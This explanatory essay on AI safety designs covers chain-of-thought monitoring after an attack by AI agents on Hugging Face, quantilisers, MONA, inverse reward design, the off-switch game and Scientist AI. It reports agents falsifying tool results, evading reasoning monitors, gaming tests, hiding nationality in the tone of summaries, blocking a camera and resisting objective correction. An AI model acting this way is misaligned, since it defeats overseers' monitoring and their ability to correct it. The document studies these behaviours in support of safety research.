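Investigators could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face incident because the agents wrote down their plans. The agents expected a scorer to read the record of their actions but apparently not their reasoning, which they made no attempt to disguise. OpenAI has since introduced a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

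Agents may have to write down much of a long plan because they can do only limited reasoning without writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks with no written reasoning. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 answered questions that take people about three minutes, with 50% reliability. The length of task that leading models can complete this way has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Although the tasks are not directly comparable, three minutes is far less than the hours that METR measures for agents that can write and use tools. A campaign lasting several days is therefore likely to leave a written trace, although a decision to cancel one booking might not.

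A plan can also be spread across several agents. In the attack, many agents each did a small part of the work and wrote little about its purpose, so a monitor that read one transcript at a time could have missed the overall aim. Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators needed AI systems to read them.

The record of actions is not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts they received, though the falsifications were all small, obvious tests. OpenAI's report says no manipulation it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

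METR treated Sol's open misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR praised OpenAI for not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. It also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra make that warning more pressing. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to stop being useful soon in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions. Incriminating reasoning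 is therefore still strong evidence of a plan, especially when the actions match it, but harmless-looking reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that no plan exists.

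## Designs that limit or remove run-time optimisation

If monitoring becomes less reliable, systems that need less of it would help. Some researchers have proposed changing how hard a planner searches, how far ahead it looks, how certain it is of its objective, or how it scores possible futures. Others have proposed building predictors that don't act, or banning the most capable planners. Developers already use one of these ideas, a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, when they train language models. Support for the other ideas comes mostly from proofs and small experiments.

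### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution, such as how often human staff would choose each plan. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random according to the base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the staff, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a full planner limited to plans the staff might have chosen.

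Taylor's main result limits the harm. A quantiliser can choose any plan $a$ at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution $\pi_0$ does. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative, even one the designers haven't thought of,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c(a)]$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example that choosing from the top 10% can multiply the expected cost by at most ten. No other strategy that obeys this limit for every possible cost achieves a higher expected score.

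At the support desk, with $q = 0.1$, the top tenth of the staff's behaviour consists of plan B (easy tickets only) and plan C (closing tickets unread). The quantiliser chooses B 99% of the time and C 1%.

| $q$ | Chance of plan C | Mean tickets closed | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 21.2 | 19.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 22.3 | 18.6 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 31.7 | 12.9 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 47.0 | −6.5 |
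| 0.001 | 100% | 200 | −200 |

With $q = 0.1$, the quantiliser does far better than the full planner, but it does worse than imitation at every $q$ below 1 because the staff's highest-scoring plans are also their worst. If answering easy tickets were really worth 30 instead of 15, the quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ would get 27.7 and the imitator 20.8. The method is useful when most of the high-scoring plans in the base distribution are good and disastrous plans are rare.

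Best-of-10 sampling meets the same limit, since a plan is at most ten times as likely to appear in ten draws as in one. It also chooses plan C about 1% of the time, but closes only 28 tickets on average. The quantiliser scores higher under the same limit on harm, which helps only if a higher score is desirable.

A planner that accepts any good-enough result might build a full maximiser, since the maximiser would produce such a result. MIRI notes that a quantiliser would usually avoid this, because people rarely build maximisers and a quantiliser can't make a rare action common.

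### Where the guarantee fails

The limit applies to each decision separately. Suppose five small changes to the ticket software, one a day, would together delete every customer's records, and the staff would make all five by chance once in ten million weeks. A quantiliser that chooses each day's action separately with $q = 0.1$ can make each change ten times as likely, and so the whole sequence $10^5$ times as likely, or once in a hundred weeks. Choosing among plans for the whole week limits the increase to a factor of ten again, but there are vastly more weekly plans to rank than daily actions. According to MIRI, quantilisers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Large harms and benefits may cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantiliser can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

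Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds by treating the true value as the score plus whatever the score leaves out. If the missing part can only lower the value, and lowers the value of the staff's plans by an average of $k$, then the quantiliser's true value is at least its average score minus $k/q$. At the ticket desk, $k$ is 1.885 and the quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ has an average score of 31.7, so its true value is at least $31.7 - 18.85 = 12.85$. Its true value equals this minimum because every plan that does worse than its score lies in the top tenth.

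The guarantee no longer holds if the missing part can be positive without limit. The best plans might then have low scores, and a quantiliser would discard them. If the missing part can be positive or negative without limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilisers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks whose scoring was deliberately flawed. In the first, a one-legged robot called a hopper was supposed to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to fall over. In the second, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and earned points indefinitely. In the third, a car earned points for being far to the right and stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish.

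The quantilisers did better than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks, but only one of them, with $q = 0.01$ on the hopper task, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, so Carey's summary that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is too strong. The theory also predicted poorly where the method would help, since the guarantee applied only to pinball, where the quantilisers did worse than imitation. This is perhaps partly because the quantilisers were networks trained on a sample of demonstrations, and only approximated the distribution in the proof.

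It isn't clear how to build a quantiliser as general as a language-model agent. A reply in the comments on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, calls training one an open problem. Drawing candidates and ranking them works when $q$ is 0.1, but reaching the top millionth takes about a million candidates per decision. Someone also has to choose the base distribution, and there may be no suitable one for tasks that no human has done.

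### Penalties for departing from a base policy

Developers more often let the system maximise its score minus a penalty for moving away from a base policy. With the KL divergence as the penalty and $\beta$ as its strength, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the score. With $\beta = 50$, the ticket desk chooses plan C about 3.5% of the time, and its average true value is 11.8. This looks much like the quantiliser. But suppose the queue grows until plan C would close 400 tickets, while the other scores stay the same. The penalised policy then chooses C 66% of the time. The quantiliser still chooses it 1% of the time, because it uses only the ranking and ignores how far ahead C is.

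A penalty on average divergence gives weak protection against the rare plans with enormous scores that heavy-tailed errors produce. Carey makes a related point about methods that pick one action by adding a reward for imitation to the score. If the possible actions form a continuum, each exact action has zero probability in the demonstrations, so the losses from these methods have no limit.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in an appendix to *MONA* that the distance a policy has moved isn't directly connected to how dangerous it is or how hard it is to supervise. An agent that rewords every reply to customers may move a long way and do no harm, while one that closes the queue unread on 1% of days instead of 0.1% has a divergence of only 0.014. Farquhar and colleagues add that the strength of the penalty is hard to choose when the overseer can't detect the bad behaviour, and that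 the quantiliser's $q$ is hard to choose too.

Even so, penalties are easy to add to existing training and don't require a list of forbidden actions. They are a reasonable precaution when the base policy is good and large errors in the score are unlikely.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Search can also be safer if it doesn't look far ahead. The ticket planner had no reason to resist replacement when its horizon was one day. But a one-day horizon would also stop it from doing anything useful that takes longer. Farquhar and colleagues try to keep the short horizon without losing the usefulness, with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

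Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA reinforces an action only for its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\right]$$

An overseer bases approval of an action on how useful they judge it will be later. The agent resembles a planner that looks one step ahead and uses a value function for everything after that, except that the value comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from observed results. The agent can still learn a multi-step plan, as long as the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

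In one of OpenAI's training examples, an agent took control of its computer to change the time on a social-media post, and the reward for finishing the task also reinforced the takeover. If the two actions had been separate steps under MONA, the takeover would have earned a high reward only if the overseer approved of it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

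In the first experiment, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward if it passed those tests. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate tests that neither agent had seen.

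In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that used only cash flow would average $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. The ordinary agent's results got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application.

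The ordinary agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never found any. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone rather than stating it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which made signalling it through tone easier to learn.

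In the third test, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from the released data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In a separate run, Farquhar and colleagues began with an agent that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop, so the result doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the trick.

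These experiments are good evidence that the training method matters even when the rewards are the same, but weaker evidence on whether people can supply the approval. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly, so the approval already contained the right answer. The two language-model tests had only two steps each.

### Where the approval comes from

Approving thousands of steps by hand would be slow, so developers would want to automate it. An obvious way is to let the task run on from each step and approve the steps that lead to good results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test, using a separate model with fixed weights to make the final decision. The agent cheated again, this time by learning to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed model.

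Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer beforehand. Even a very good forecaster can cause trouble. If the overseer asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will do, traders who notice the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without learning why.

Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with two trained classifiers, one that estimated the probability of intended behaviour and one that estimated the probability of cheating. The agent in the best run never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so the absence of cheating is almost no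 evidence of safety. It remains unknown whether longer training would produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

MONA reduces a system's ability even when the approval is good. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that at first baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA can still do more than copy experts. If the approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each action, choosing the action with the highest estimate at each step does at least as well as the expert, and possibly better.

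The method also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming test, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It can also learn to make its actions sound better than they are, because the overseer's opinion is now part of the reward. A designer can shrink the steps until a person can judge each one, but oversight then takes more work, and it may be harder to see what the steps do together.

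Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. It removes the reward for setting up later tricks, but a network could still plan at run time because of something it learned earlier, such as a character from its other training. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. A year and a half later, agents that had learned from rewards for getting round obstacles attacked Hugging Face, which strengthens the case for trying MONA on real agents.

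### Treating the stated objective as evidence

The designs so far leave the objective unchanged and limit how the planner uses it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes a planner that is uncertain about its objective. The paper treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants.

The planner assumes that the designer chose the written reward $\tilde r$ because it produced good behaviour in the training environment. For each possible true reward $r$, it asks how likely the designer would have been to write $\tilde r$:

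$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta \times \text{true value, under } r, \text{ of what } \tilde r \text{ produces in training}\big)$$

Here $\beta$ describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a *prior*, the planner's initial probability for each $r$. The training environment gives no information about things that weren't in it, so the planner stays uncertain about them.

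The researchers tested this in a grid called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but the training map had no lava and the written reward didn't account for it. When lava appeared on the test map, the robot inferred that the written reward didn't cover it and went round it. In a harder version, the robot had to work from raw observations, with no ready-made category for lava, and still avoided it.

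The robot avoided lava because it combined its uncertainty with risk-averse planning. Suppose the ticket software has the archive button from the earlier example, and pressing it would archive all 200 tickets. Each archived ticket might be worth 1 to the managers, or −1 if the customer still needs help. Honest work is worth 20. If the planner gives each possibility a probability of 50%, pressing the button is worth 0 on average, so the planner leaves it alone. If it gives the good possibility a probability of 90%, the average is 160 and it presses the button. A planner that judges each plan by its worst case compares −200 with 20 and works honestly with either probability.

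This kind of caution also makes a planner avoid unfamiliar things that would be useful. The robot in Lavaland would have the same reason to avoid an unfamiliar bridge as unfamiliar lava. A worst-case planner is safe only if the true reward is among those it considers. If the prior gives no probability to archived tickets being harmful, the planner will still press the button. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes little about the true reward beyond a prior over possible rewards. But for a task like customer support, nobody knows how to write a prior that covers everything people care about.

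### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the objective can also give a planner a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in a simple model, the off-switch game. A robot has a plan whose true value $U$ it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan to a human, who can let it continue or switch it off. If the human knows $U$ and always decides correctly, proposing the plan is worth

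$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The right-hand side is the better of the two options that don't involve the human, so the robot never loses by asking.

Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of $8 - 4 = 4$. Asking the human first has an expected value of 8, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. The robot therefore has an incentive to let the human switch it off.

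Asking helps only because the robot is in doubt. If it is certain that the plan is worth 10, asking is also worth 10, so acting at once is better if asking takes any time or effort. This is true even when the certainty is unjustified. A planner whose prior excludes the true objective may become more confident as it learns, settle on the wrong objective that best fits the evidence, and stop asking.

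Human error also weakens the robot's incentive to ask. If the human always stops bad plans but wrongly stops good ones half the time, asking is worth 4, the same as acting. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot estimates that it would do better to act without asking. This is sensible if the estimate is right, but dangerous if the robot has mistaken a correct objection for an error.

These proposals address a wrong objective directly instead of trying to contain it. But they require a planner that explicitly represents its uncertainty about the objective. A language model can write that it is unsure what the user wants, but this doesn't show that this uncertainty controls its choices in the way the off-switch game requires.

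### Scoring the future by the present objective

A planner that expects its reward to be read from a database may try to change the database. One remedy is for the planner to score each predicted future state with its current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. Everitt, Hutter and others develop this idea in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and call it *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function.

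Suppose the present reward function counts tickets closed, and the planner evaluates a plan to rewrite the function so that every day scores the maximum. A day spent on the rewrite closes no tickets, so the plan scores badly under the present function. The planner can predict that it would report a perfect score after the rewrite, but this doesn't raise the plan's score under the present function.

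The difficulty appears when people want to change the reward function for good reasons. Suppose the support desk's planner can no longer choose plan C and closes 30 tickets a day with plan B. Tomorrow the managers will correct its objective, after which it will choose plan A and close 20. It could prevent the correction by spending half of today on it. Over ten days, the present objective gives

$$\text{accept: } 30 + 9\times 20 = 210 \qquad\qquad \text{prevent: } 15 + 9\times 30 = 285$$

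so the planner prevents the correction. Everitt and his co-authors give the example of an agent that collects rocks in a world where a user may change its reward function. The best plan for one version of their agent is to avoid the user and go on collecting rocks.

A second version plans as if its reward function will never change. At the support desk, it predicts 30 tickets a day whatever the managers do, so accepting the correction is worth 300, preventing it is worth 285, and it accepts. Ignoring the correction's effect on its later behaviour makes it a worse planner, because it may begin a long project that its corrected successor will abandon. It also has no reason to help the managers make the correction.

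Current-reward evaluation is easy to implement in a system like PlaNet, which has a separate reward model that engineers can copy and hold fixed. It removes one motive for tampering, but it doesn't improve the objective or prevent an agent from manipulating the input to the sensors that the reward function relies on. If the current reward function counts boxes by camera, for example, the agent can still score well by blocking the camera.

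### Guardrails on the plans

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for systems that act only by planning, with safety built into what they optimise. In his 2022 proposal, a world model predicts the results of actions, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Some costs come from the task, while others, which he later called *guardrail objectives*, are fixed and apply to every task. A household robot might have a high cost for moving a knife quickly near a person, whatever meal it is preparing.

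A guardrail has an advantage over relying on training to make a network behave well, because it is part of every decision at run time and engineers can inspect, test and change it without retraining the whole system. It is a sensible design where people can define the danger and sensors can detect it, as with speed and distance for a robot arm.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2023 that LeCun's proposal leaves the central technical problem unsolved. Nobody knows how to write a cost function that makes a system care about people in general. The proposal also relies on a trained critic to estimate costs further in the future, and in new situations the critic's estimates may differ from the costs it learned to predict. Something similar happened with the CoinRun agent, whose critic gave the end wall a high value but not the coin.

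The ticket desk example shows how search can get around a guardrail. Suppose the designers forbid closing a ticket that nobody has opened. This rules out Plan C, but a planner can open each ticket for a tenth of a second and then close it, which satisfies the rule and does the same harm. If the designers add a minimum reading time, the planner will search for another gap. Each rule may still be worth having because it removes some bad plans and makes others harder to carry out, but it doesn't make the objective include what customers need.

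A guardrail also checks predicted results, so if the world model wrongly predicts that nobody is standing near the robot, the plan passes. A guardrail therefore depends on the safeguards against model exploitation, such as ensembles and a limited horizon.

### Predictors that don't act

A more radical proposal is to build very capable AI systems that have no goals in the world. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose one such system, *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system could help with scientific research, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people work out how to build more powerful systems safely. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

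A predictor can still influence the world through its answers. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded in training for predictions that turn out to be accurate could learn to make predictions like this. Bengio and colleagues discuss two protections. One is to use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, which leaves no reward for influencing events. The other is to ask only *counterfactual* questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the answer.

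These measures address the training incentive for a predictor to use its own influence, but a network trained this way might still contain a learned optimiser. The proposal is mainly a research plan, and its safety would depend on details that researchers have not yet tested in a very capable system.

Users could also undermine the proposal. A system that accurately answers "what would happen if I did this?" is a world model, and anyone could turn it into a planner with a loop like the one in Veedrac's story. A better predictor would make that planner more effective. Companies have strong reasons to build such planners, since customers will pay for completed work.

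Scientist AI could be used to check agents instead of replacing them. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. This keeps much of the agent's usefulness, but the agent's search for a good plan can also find harmful plans that the predictor misses. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans. It will almost certainly block a single harmful plan, but if the agent can generate a thousand, with independent chances of getting through, about ten will pass, and the agent may choose the one that scores highest. The check would be much stronger if agents had only a few attempts and a blocked plan led to an investigation instead of another try.

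The non-agentic design protects people only if someone also controls who can use the predictor, how many questions they can ask, and what they can connect it to. With those controls, it is the only one of these designs that offers a powerful source of advice without needing to be given an objective in the world. Using it is slower, because people have to read the advice and decide what to do with it.

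### Banning the most capable long-term planners

If a design can be safe only while nobody builds a planner from it, the remaining option is to restrict planners by law. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. These are systems that plan over long horizons more effectively than people do. They also proposed that governments control the resources needed to build such systems.

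They prefer a ban to safety testing because a capable enough planner could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test that gave it a real chance to do harm would itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. The agents predicted what the scorer would check and looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, although they did so clumsily and wrote down their reasoning.

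An advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to identify the system's objective or show that a safeguard will work under strong search. It would also still allow many useful systems, including planners with short horizons, imitators and route finders. But it would give up any benefits a capable long-term planner might bring, for instance in medicine, and a country that enforced it alone might only move the work to other countries.

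It would be hard to say which systems a ban on long-horizon planners covers. A chess program plans many moves ahead but is harmless. A language model may have no fixed horizon, because the length of its plans depends on its tools, its memory and how long the surrounding program lets it run. Regulators could limit the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure, but this would treat a predictor and a planner of the same size alike. If they judged each finished product instead, someone could turn a permitted predictor into a forbidden planner with a few lines of code. A workable rule would probably need both a threshold for the model and limits on how operators may run it.
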